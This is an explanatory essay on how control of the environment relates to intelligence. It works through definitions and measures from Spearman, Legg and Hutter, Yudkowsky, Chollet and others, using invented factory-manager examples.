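# Control of the environment as a sign and an effect of intelligence in humans, animals and machines

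## What does it mean to call control a sign or an effect of intelligence?

Control of the environment is, roughly, the ability to bring about the state of affairs one has chosen. People commonly treat it as a mark of intelligence, whether in a manager who keeps a difficult factory running, an animal that works out how to open a latched box, or an AI system that finishes a long programming job without help. Psychologists and biologists study the connection between control and intelligence in people and animals, and some AI researchers include control in their definitions of intelligence. They do not all have the same connection in mind, and some of their disagreements arise from words with several meanings.

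Suppose two managers, Ines and Tom, are equally able. Ines runs a factory for a year on a budget of ten million pounds. She replaces worn machines before they fail, keeps spare parts in stock, and meets her production target in eleven months out of twelve. Tom then runs the same factory for a year on two million. A machine breaks in February, he can't afford the part until April, and he meets the target in only five of the twelve months. Ines controlled the factory better than Tom did, although she is no cleverer than he is.

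An onlooker who knows only the production figures would probably call Ines the more intelligent of the two. What sort of mistake that is depends on which of these claims the onlooker had in mind:

- *The evidence claim:* control is evidence of intelligence. Learning that someone steers her surroundings well should raise our estimate of how intelligent she is.
- *The cause claim:* intelligence is one of the causes of control. Make someone more intelligent, leave everything else alone, and she will usually control more.
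- *The meaning claim:* control is what the word "intelligence" means.

The factory example is a problem only for the meaning claim. Read plainly, that claim makes Ines more intelligent than Tom, and it would make Tom more intelligent if someone sent him another eight million pounds. In an online discussion, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, one participant raised the same problem, noting that a billion dollars would vastly increase a person's ability to achieve goals without changing anything we'd want to call intelligence. Another replied that money belongs to the state of the world, and that a good definition counts only what an agent brings with it into every environment, namely its reasoning. That is a serious reply. Definitions also differ in how closely they tie intelligence to control. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It,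 makes steering part of the concept, while *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses a definition based on adaptation, under which an intelligent system can still fail.

The evidence claim and the cause claim can both be true. Fever, for example, is evidence of infection because infection causes it. Infection is still not the same thing as a high temperature, since heatstroke also produces one, and aspirin can bring the temperature down while the infection continues. An observation E is evidence for a hypothesis H whenever P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not H), that is, whenever E is more likely if H is true than if it is false. Suppose 60 per cent of infected patients have a fever and 5 per cent of other patients do. A fever then multiplies the odds of infection by twelve. In a heatwave the figures might be 70 and 35 per cent, so a fever would only double the odds, even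 though infection still causes fever.

Factory budgets raise the same problem as the heatwave in the fever example. If budgets explain most of the difference in output between factories, a good production record is weak evidence of a clever manager, even if clever managers get more out of the same money.

The claim that intelligence means control is harder to reconcile with the claim that intelligence causes control. If intelligence is the same thing as control, it can't also be one of the causes of control, any more than being unmarried causes a man to be a bachelor.

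### Agents, control, scope of action and power

An agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. People, wasps, companies and thermostats are all agents. The definition is deliberately broad, so that we can ask what a thing controls without first deciding how intelligent it is. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes agency, which makes intervention possible, from intelligence, which manages the quality of the intervention. An agent's environment is everything outside it that it can sense or affect. For a person, that includes prices, laws and other people as well as walls and weather.

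Control is reliably bringing about a chosen state of the environment that would probably not have come about otherwise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what most parts of this definition rule out. Humanity does not control the sunrise by wanting it, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating gets what she wanted but could not do so reliably. A thermostat keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C, but a person chose the temperature, so on the paper's account the goal is hers and the thermostat is the system she uses to reach it. The paper counts both setting and reaching goals as part of control. It leaves open how much reliability control requires, since a computer that has to run 95 per cent of the time and an artist who hopes to make good art call for different standards.

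Scope of action is what an agent is physically able and permitted to do, whether or not it does it well. A novice and a grandmaster facing the same chess position have the same scope of action because they have the same legal moves. Tom could not buy the spare part in February because he did not have the money, and better thinking would not have changed that. Information theory has a similar measure called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into the later state of its surroundings. An agent that can put the world into any of eight distinguishable states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions change nothing has none. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the agent's body and its connection to the world, not as a measure of its decision-making, which may use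 less than the full capacity.

Power is control over people and resources, and it comes largely from position, wealth or authority. The online essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence* attributes power mostly to having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

Writers use the word "control" for nearly all of this. Chin and colleagues quote a military definition, the authority a commander exercises over some of the activities of other organisations, and an engineering definition, making an output behave as desired by manipulating an input. The military sense is a kind of power, while the engineering sense is much nearer to control as defined above. Switching between the two seriously weakens arguments. For example, "Control matters more than intelligence" is a substantial claim about history if control means authority. If control means reliably getting what one chose,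 the sentence means only that a result matters more than one of its causes, and it is hard to see what would count for or against it.

### What feeds into control

Intelligence contributes to control, and so do knowledge, resources, scope of action and luck. For example, Ines may work out why a machine keeps jamming (intelligence), or already know because she has seen that model jam before (knowledge). She needs money for the repair (resources) and permission to stop the line while someone does it (scope of action). It also helps if no flood closes the road that week (luck).

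Control has to be reliable, so one lucky month only looks like control, and a longer record reduces the effect of luck. But no record is long enough to average out lasting luck, such as that of a person who inherits a factory and benefits from it for decades.

Control can also affect its own causes. A manager who has a good year can pay for training and better machines, which increase the manager's knowledge, resources and scope of action the next year. Education may also improve the skills that intelligence tests measure. So when researchers find that intelligence and control go together, some of the influence may have run from control to intelligence.

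The causes do not simply add up, either. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) proposes what it calls a competence circuit, which splits competence into three pathways:

competence = IKC + KC + C

Here I is intelligence, K is knowledge, and C is "control" in the sense of authority or access, which roughly covers what the vocabulary above calls scope of action and resources. The KC term represents getting results by following known procedures, and the C term represents the impact of access with little understanding behind it. If we treat the letters as quantities, the right-hand side factors into C × (1 + K × (1 + I)). The total is therefore zero when C is zero, however intelligent the agent is, and it reduces to C when K is zero. Each additional unit of intelligence adds K × C to the total.

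In an invented example, both factory managers have I = 2 and K = 1, while Ines has C = 5 and Tom has C = 1. Ines scores 20 and Tom scores 4. An extra unit of intelligence would add five points to her score and one to his. The formula is a sketch of pathways, and the scores are not measurements. But if causes multiply in anything like this way, intelligence could matter a great deal to each person's control and still correlate only weakly with control across a population whose members have very unequal access and money.

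### From scores to something unobserved

Researchers can't observe intelligence directly, so they use indicators, which are observable quantities that serve as evidence of it, such as exam marks, puzzle scores or production figures. Much of the method for reasoning from indicators goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He tested 123 people on how finely they could tell apart musical tones, shades or weights, and for groups of schoolchildren he compared the results with their standing in class or their reputation for good sense. To grade good sense, he asked the oldest child in a village school to rank the others for sharpness outside lessons. As she left, the second-oldest came in to answer the same questions, so that neither knew beforehand what he wanted.

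The basic tool is correlation, a number between −1 and +1. It is positive when people who score high on one measure tend to score high on another, zero when there is no such tendency, and negative when high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other. If x and y are a person's distances from the average on the two measures, the correlation is the sum of xy over everyone, divided by √(Σx² × Σy²) to keep the result between −1 and +1. Spearman took a correlation too large to be chance as a sign that the two measures share something. He compared it to two people whose fortunes rise and fall together because both own some of the same stock.

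What the two measures share may be something nobody was asking about. That is confounding: an outside factor that influences both measures and distorts the relation between them. In one of his series, pitch discrimination correlated at −0.39 with teachers' ratings of intelligence, as if the duller children had the better ears. Age was behind it. Older children heard finer differences, while the teachers' ratings favoured the younger ones. The standard formula for taking out a third factor subtracts the product of the two correlations with age (0.69 and 0.81, of opposite sign) and rescales:

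(−0.39 + 0.69 × 0.81) / √((1 − 0.69²) × (1 − 0.81²)) ≈ 0.40

Spearman reported a correlation of +0.41, but warned that the series was too small and noisy to show much beyond the danger of being misled by a third factor, in this case age. For the factories, that factor could be family wealth. It can pay for the schooling that raises a manager's test scores and the machines that raise her output, so the two would rise together even if her intelligence contributed nothing.

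His best-known result comes from a preparatory school, where he had marks in four subjects, a test of pitch and a ranking for musical talent. These are the correlations Spearman observed, before any correction:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
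| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. A boy who did well in Greek and Latin also tended to do well in mathematics, and even at telling two tones apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in many batteries of mental tests.

A statistician can account for such a table by supposing a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that varies between people and is related to all the scores. If a single latent variable fully explained the table, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the latent variable. Fitting one such variable to the table gives loadings of about 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music. Their product is 0.62, close to the observed correlation of 0.63. The fit is worse for mathematics and pitch, where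 the product is 0.50 and the observed correlation is 0.45. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that captures most of what the scores share.

Spearman also wanted to show that the common element in intelligence was the same as the common element in the senses. Measurement errors shrink correlations, so he estimated the shrinkage from how well repeated measurements agreed. To test the method, he had a man and a woman each shoot several times at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, while his own rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and hers at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, which is right, since they had aimed at the same bands. The same calculation for the village children, 0.38 divided by √(0.55 × 0.25), also gives about 1, and he concluded that the two common elements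 coincide. The arithmetic is sound, but the correction nearly triples the raw correlation, and the sample was only twenty-four children.

The data have other weaknesses. The main preparatory-school results rest on 22 boys, all of whom took music lessons. *Spearman's School data*, an unsigned online reanalysis, notes an error that the psychologist Raymond Fancher reported in 1985: the village list ranks two children sixth for cleverness and nobody sixteenth. With the error corrected, the nine correlations between the senses and the ratings of intelligence average 0.39, against the 0.38 that Spearman published, so that finding holds up. But the correlation between telling tones apart and telling shades apart is −0.02, which is essentially zero.

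A general factor describes how members of a group differ, so it gives a person's standing relative to the group, not an absolute amount of intelligence. Spearman wrote of a common function "or group of functions" and put off the question of its nature. Researchers still dispute whether *g* causes the scores or only summarises them.

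## How do definitions of intelligence use control?

Some definitions of intelligence treat control as one ability among several, and others treat it as the purpose of intelligence. A few define intelligence entirely as control, and only these imply that the two words mean the same thing.

### Dealing with the environment

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Several leave out control. For example, the psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, which a person can do with little control over their surroundings.

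Alfred Binet, who published an early intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, thought that the fundamental faculty in intelligence was judgement. His other names for it included good sense, initiative and "the faculty of adapting ones self to circumstances". People can adapt to their circumstances without controlling them, as when someone learns to sleep through traffic noise. For Binet, control is therefore at most a component of intelligence.

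David Wechsler, who designed some of the best-known intelligence scales, made control a component of intelligence. His definition combines acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. Someone who reasons brilliantly but never gets anything done would have only part of what Wechsler meant by intelligence.

Robert Sternberg has used control in all three ways. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, quote his 2011 definition, which lists adapting to one's surroundings alongside learning from experience and so makes adaptation one component of intelligence. In an interview that Legg and Hutter collected, he described "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants from life within one's own society, which comes close to making control the whole of intelligence. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to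 General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) makes adaptation the purpose of intelligence, asking what learning and reasoning are for if not for adapting to the environment.

Robert Sternberg recognizes that adaptation in the ordinary biological sense is too broad to define intelligence. Cockroaches have survived for roughly 300 million years by adapting to their environment, and few people would call them clever. So he adds two abilities: changing the environment to suit oneself, which is control, and finding or creating a new one. As an example of adaptive skill, he cites Yup'ik children in Alaska, who can take a dog sled across scores of miles of winter tundra without obvious landmarks. He writes that most of their teachers would die in the attempt.

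Sternberg applies the standard to humanity. Air pollution kills about 4.2 million people a year, and people with high test scores helped to build the technology behind it, so he counts polluting as low in adaptive intelligence. He grants that someone who blames greed or short-term thinking instead could be largely right about general intelligence, but not about adaptive intelligence, which by definition requires behaviour that helps a species or its genes to survive. This reply works only because his definition includes the outcome. Intelligence then depends partly on how the species fares, which a single clever person can do little to influence.

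Gignac and Szodorai object that adaptation often has nothing to do with thinking. For example, skin tans in the sun, and birds migrate partly by instinct. Sternberg's broader sense of adaptation excludes tanning, which changes only the person, but it doesn't obviously exclude migration, since a migrating bird finds a new environment.

### Success averaged over every environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would work for any machine. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, reduced a handful of expert definitions to one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

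Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a rule of the same kind that produces the agent's next observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A simple environment might give a reward of 1 for warm, 0.3 for hot and 0 for cold or roasting. The reward is the agent's measure of how well it is doing, so nobody has to explain the goal in words.

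V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. If agents run forever, which one has the higher total can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent picks 1 and no reward when it picks 0. One agent tosses a coin every turn. Another picks 0 for 100 turns, 1 for the next 4,900, and tosses a coin after that. After 100 turns, the first agent has about 50 and the second has 0. After 5,000 turns, the first has about 2,500 and the second has 4,900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by admitting only environments whose rewards add up to 1 or less, so each environment determines how much early and late rewards matter.

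K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. The sum includes every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards meet the limit. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, and point out that intelligence tests already apply the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

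An agent that acts at random scores low on this measure. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher than the random agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score.

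The formula also works for the two factory managers. Their budgets are part of the environment, μ, and only their ways of choosing are part of the agent, π, so Ines and Tom get the same score if they would choose alike in every situation. Unearned success doesn't affect the ranking either, because an environment that gives every agent the same reward raises all the scores equally. The computer scientist John McCarthy similarly defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

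A more serious difficulty is that K depends on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The length of the shortest program for an environment differs between any two general-purpose machines by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large enough to reverse a ranking. For example, one could alter such a machine so that the one-bit program 0 runs chess, while for any program starting with 1 the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as before. The altered machine can still run everything, but chess now has a weight of one half, and all the other environments together weigh less than that. If Deep Blue earns nearly all the reward available at chess, it will outrank practically any learner that earns nothing at chess, however well that learner does everywhere else.

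Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, which should exclude one with the rules of chess built in. They expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but it could matter a good deal for agents simpler than the machine. Rankings of simple agents with similar scores are therefore uncertain. Because no program can calculate K in general, they propose replacing it with a measure of complexity that also counts how long a program takes to run.

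### Optimization power and its price

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed scoring a single result instead. His measure, optimization power, asks how small a target the agent hit:

optimization power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a panel has ten on-off switches, giving 1,024 equally likely settings, and Ines ranks the settings by preference. If she gets her first choice, the share of settings at least as good is 1/1,024 and she scores 10 bits. If she gets her third choice, the share is 3/1,024 and she scores about 8.4 bits. Her 512th choice, the last in the better half, scores 1 bit.

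This measure is close to control because it gives high scores for reaching a chosen state that chance would rarely produce, but it leaves out reliability. A person who wins a lottery at odds of one in fourteen million scores nearly 24 bits for that draw. Averaging over many attempts removes most of the luck, although an agent that picks at random from 1,024 ranked outcomes still averages about 1.4 bits.

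We also have to know what the agent wants. In *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion of the proposal, one participant suggests scoring the agent against every possible goal and keeping the highest score. The same participant points out that everything would then count as having the goal of obeying the laws of physics and achieving it perfectly.

Another participant compares two problems. In one, the agent is given x and z and must find a y such that x + y = z. In the other, it must find values that make a logical formula true. We can set up the problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which gives their solutions the same score in bits. The first needs only subtraction, but nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of the second. The measure depends on how rare a good answer is, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

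A gift of ten billion dollars would increase a person's optimization power, or ability to achieve goals, without making them more intelligent. Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book, uses this example and proposes dividing optimization power by the resources used. It defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means that the agent can optimize in many areas of life. For example, a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can learn from both.

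Dividing optimization power by resources can give equally able agents different scores. If we use months on target as a rough stand-in for optimization power, Ines achieved eleven months with ten million pounds, or 1.1 months per million, and Tom achieved five with two million, or 2.5 per million. By this measure Tom is more than twice as intelligent as Ines, although they are equally able, because the first few million pounds buy more than the last few. Similarly, a blind search that tries random settings and keeps the best will reach roughly 10 bits after a thousand tries and 20 after a million. The agent running it gains about five hundred times fewer bits per try in the longer search, though it is no less intelligent.

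It is fairer to compare two agents on the same budget, but someone still has to choose which resource to budget. Suppose two planning programs each reach a 10-bit result. One takes two hours and 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the other takes twenty hours and 2 kilowatt-hours. The first is ten times as efficient in its use of time, but the second is ten times as efficient in its use of electricity. The idea of optimization doesn't determine which resource to count. Time is what matters to a doctor in an emergency, but electricity may well matter more for a satellite running on a small solar panel.

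### Prediction and steering

A later account, in the online notes to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering and compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamsters' muscles have little in common inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that predicts and steers counts as intelligent on this account, whatever goes on inside it.

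The two are separated because only prediction has an objective score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky. If we pay her the probability she gave to whatever happens, she earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting honestly. (The notes give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) She would average 0.8 by claiming to be certain of blue, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Paying her the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. The logarithm also gives the same total whether she forecasts colour and rain as one question or as two. Forecasters who start with the same information and keep improving will tend to agree, because they are all predicting the same sky.

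Steering has no such common answer, because two equally skilled generals may want opposite results. If Alice hates pineapple on pizza and Bob loves it, getting a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. The notes support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Roughly, under this theorem, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others without wasting opportunities behaves as if it had beliefs, which can be checked against the world, and a scale of preferences, which can be anything. So to judge an agent's steering, an observer has to find out what outcome the agent wanted.

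The two kinds of work also depend on each other. Predicting well may require experiments, and someone has to plan those and obtain the equipment, such as stronger magnets when the first ones fail.

This account is closer than Wechsler's to the claim that intelligence means control, because it treats steering as half of intelligence. It therefore has the same old difficulty separating intelligence from resources. The chess program Stockfish, which the notes give as an example of steering, would steer the board better if it started with an extra queen, even though the program itself would be unchanged.

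### Intelligence behind success

Other researchers distinguish intelligence from the success it produces. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and treats skill as the output. A designer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone doesn't show how well the system learns. Legg and Hutter's formula would still count such skill as intelligence, since it doesn't take into account where an agent's way of choosing came from.

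In Chollet's formula, each task contributes roughly

value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that is still missing when the system has only its starting knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had from the beginning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives along the way. The formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required skill scores less.

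Suppose two systems reach the same skill, with a value of 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.3, it scores 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. If the second needs 0.7, it scores 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The first is twice as intelligent by this measure, although both end up controlling the task equally well. A system with the solution already built in faces almost no generalisation difficulty, so its score is close to zero.

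Chollet thinks we can safely take a person's skill at chess as a sign of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing the game and a good player must have learned it. A chess program may instead owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers. Control of a chess game is therefore better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program.

Chollet also has to choose a resource, and he chooses information. He lists computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives that might suit other purposes. His formula depends on which tasks we value, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

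Gignac and Szodorai think Chollet puts too much emphasis on learning, which is only one of many mental abilities. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive" processes. For artificial systems, they replace these processes with computational algorithms. The definition still includes achieving goals, but it refers to what a person could achieve at her best rather than what she has achieved. People often don't use their full ability, and the correlation between intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity is only about 0.45.

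The word "novel" separates intelligence from achievement, which is how far a person has developed her potential in a particular field through teaching or practice. A student who passes a law exam has studied for it, so the exam measures achievement. Scores on tests of intelligence and academic achievement are correlated, but they share less than half their variance (a correlation below about 0.71). Expertise is a more advanced form of achievement. Most adults can repeat a string of about seven digits. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. In other research, training people to remember digits did not improve their memory for letters.

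Skilled control may come from practice rather than much intelligence, and an intelligent agent may start badly because it lacks practice. But it is hard to check whether a task is new to an agent. A puzzle that is new to one person may closely resemble one that another did at school, and checking whether a task is new to an AI system requires knowing what was in its training data. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems showed achievement, and perhaps expertise, more than intelligence. Their conclusion applied to the systems and tests of the time, and the definition doesn't rule out artificial intelligence.

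Two proposals from 2026 move further from control. *On the universal definition of intelligence* starts from prediction but argues that prediction alone doesn't explain how a forecast leads to useful behaviour. It therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. Including benefit makes intelligence depend on circumstances again. Two neighbours may both foresee a flood when only the richer one can afford to move. Unless the definition excludes the effects of money and position, the richer neighbour will count as more intelligent.

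Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence without using goals or rewards. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other. By his figures, a multiplication table with 100 entries of about 7 bits each scores log₂ 100 / 700, or roughly 0.01, and a bigger table scores lower. A short program that multiplies numbers of any length has a fixed description but can produce unlimited answers, so its score keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says that such a program "knows" multiplication.

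A calculator can score well on this measure without moving anything in the world. But a program that copies whatever it receives would also score very well on the ratio alone, because it is very short and has endless independent outputs. It fails as a multiplier because its answers are wrong. Choi requires correct outputs across a domain, and correctness has to be judged against a standard, much as success has to be judged against a goal.

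### Control without a goal

It is also possible to keep control and drop the goal. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv did this with empowerment, the measure of what an agent's actions could change:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the average number of bits someone learns about what the agent did by seeing only the later state. "Max" means the largest value over all the ways the agent might pick its actions.

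If a lamp has an "on" button and an "off" button that always work, an agent using them has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If each button does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, empowerment falls to 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.53 bits.

An agent's measured control also depends on its position. On a large empty grid, an agent that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions can reach any of 13 squares in two turns, which gives it log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, of control. In a corner, the same agent is just as intelligent but can reach only six squares, which gives it about 2.6 bits.

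Empowerment therefore avoids the problem that unknown goals pose for optimization power. But like scope of action, it is the same for a beginner and a world champion in the same chess position. If someone sent Tom another eight million pounds, his empowerment would rise before he had decided what to spend it on.

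## Why does correlation with intelligence not make control its definition?

If intelligence means control, then whoever controls the most is the most intelligent. Patel (2026), a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, recalls in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that someone asked him what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point and added that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

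The argument requires only that rulers are not the cleverest people alive, and Patel calls the living ones obviously competent and clever. Stalin could move factories, borders and whole peoples, so he could achieve more of his goals, in more areas of life, than almost anyone before him. Most people would not conclude that he was more intelligent than Einstein. If they are right, the definition is wrong or needs revising.

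Patel suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about how control relates to intelligence, because they isolate strategic reasoning. Two Go players share a board and have the same kinds of move, so the one who ends up controlling it has usually thought better. Stalin had a secret police and most of his opponents did not, so his control over them is weaker evidence that he thought better.

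### Cases that separate control from intelligence

The difference between control and intelligence is clearest when one changes and the other doesn't. A defence minister can move an army on Monday, lose office on Tuesday and have no official power by Wednesday, though her mind is the same as it was. Her successor has gained the power she lost without becoming any more intelligent.

An heir can have a great deal of control without ever having held a job. Suppose he inherits a shipping company that other people run for him. If he wants a house on a cliff, he can get one by paying architects who know how to build it.

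A thermostat holds a room at 20°C more steadily than most people could by hand, yet it understands nothing. Chin and colleagues credit the control to the person who chose the temperature, but turning a dial to 20 takes very little intelligence. A seven-year-old could do it as well as a heating engineer.

Intelligent people can also have little control over their environment. A mathematician in solitary confinement may prove a theorem in her head, but she can't decide when the light goes off. A scientist with total paralysis may understand her illness better than her doctors do but be unable to scratch her nose. Patel gives the historical example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died too poor to pay for his own funeral. His invention changed the world more than most rulers have, but in ways he didn't choose.

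Some of these cases are less clear than they look, since the minister may have needed intelligence to win office and a foolish heir may lose his fortune. Both points support the claims that control is evidence of intelligence and that intelligence causes control, which can hold despite exceptions. They don't show that control and intelligence are the same thing, because that claim allows no exceptions.

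### Why the people with most control need not be the most intelligent

A simple model shows how many exceptions to expect. Suppose that

control = 0.5 × intelligence + other causes

Suppose that control and intelligence both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Suppose also that intelligence is a cause of control, so that raising someone's intelligence by one standard deviation raises her control by half of one, and that the other causes of control are independent of intelligence. The correlation between control and intelligence is then 0.5.

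The top 1 per cent in control all lie at least 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and their mean is about 2.67. Their mean intelligence is half that, or about 1.33 standard deviations above the average. On the usual IQ scale, where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, that is an IQ of about 120. Roughly one person in eleven scores higher.

Only about 13 per cent of the people in the top 1 per cent in control are also in the top 1 per cent in intelligence. The rest reached that level of control with more help from the other causes, such as money, position and luck. Even the top one in a million in control would have an average IQ of about 137, which more than 6,000 people in a population of a million would exceed.

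Control is still good evidence of intelligence in this model. Someone with an IQ of 145 has about a 17 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent in control, while someone with an IQ of 100 has a chance of less than 0.5 per cent. The person with the higher IQ is therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be in that group, although most people in it have IQs well below 145.

The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and a correlation of 0.2 would bring the average IQ of the top 1 per cent down to about 108. Real wealth and authority also don't follow a bell curve, since a few people have enormous amounts of both, so the model fits people's ranking in control better than it fits the amounts they have. Patel remarks that physicists are not running the world, but the model, though rough, is enough to show that we should expect this even if intelligence is a substantial cause of control.

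We can't determine from correlation alone whether two things are the same. Measurement error can lower the correlation between two measures of a single thing, as it did for Spearman's target shooters. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make one thing the definition of the other. If every animal with a heart had kidneys, and every animal with kidneys had a heart, "has a heart" still wouldn't mean "has kidneys".

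### Can a measure be a definition?

A view called operationalism would turn a good measure into a definition. The American physicist P. W. Bridgman wrote in 1927 that by a concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations", the steps we take to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the view to the intuition that we don't know what a concept means until we have a way of measuring it. According to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, psychologists embraced operationalism far more eagerly than the physicists for whom Bridgman intended it.

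If we take operationalism literally, every instrument defines its own concept. Temperature by mercury thermometer and temperature by electrical sensor would be two different things, and we would have no reason to care whether they agreed. *Operationism again* gives the example of a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around his belly that both read 37. The agreement means nothing, because no concept connects the two readings. Agreement between two thermometers is informative because we already think of temperature as the thing they both respond to. Even B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, wrote in *Cumulative Record* that nobody could take Bridgman's claim literally.

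The philosopher Ned Block also points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that an operational definition makes the measuring instrument infallible. If we define intelligence as passing a test, we can't ask whether someone passed by accident or failed because she was ill. Likewise, if we define it as meeting production targets, we can't ask whether Tom missed his because he had no money for the spare part. But that is a sensible question, since he did miss them for that reason.

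The best-known operational definition in psychology is older than Bridgman's book. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring (1923) wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this modestly, though people often quote it as an absurdity. He called the definition narrow, offered it as a starting point until further research allowed psychologists to extend it, and wished they had picked a more technical word.

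Boring also distinguished tested intelligence from what people can do with it. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work an engine can do in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that use that power. Some US Army surgeons scored low on the Army's intelligence tests but had the knowledge and skill their job required. Boring's explanation was that they had taken longer to acquire them. On his account, then, a surgeon's control over what happens on the operating table differs from her intelligence, though he expected the two to be related.

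*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) defends a version of Boring's definition. The defence depends on the theory that memory, language and other abilities help one another to develop, so that test scores correlate without any single cause behind them. If that is right, an intelligence score is an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices. We choose what goes into an index for practical reasons, such as how well it predicts success at school or work. The paper suggests that even the number of books a person owns could be part of the index.

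On this view, the index could include measures of control. That is probably the best case for making control part of the definition, but accepting it means giving up the idea that intelligence explains control, which most people who connect the two want to keep. The Dow Jones average doesn't cause economic growth, and similarly an index of control couldn't explain why some people have more control than others, because only the abilities behind it could.

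### Signs that point to something else

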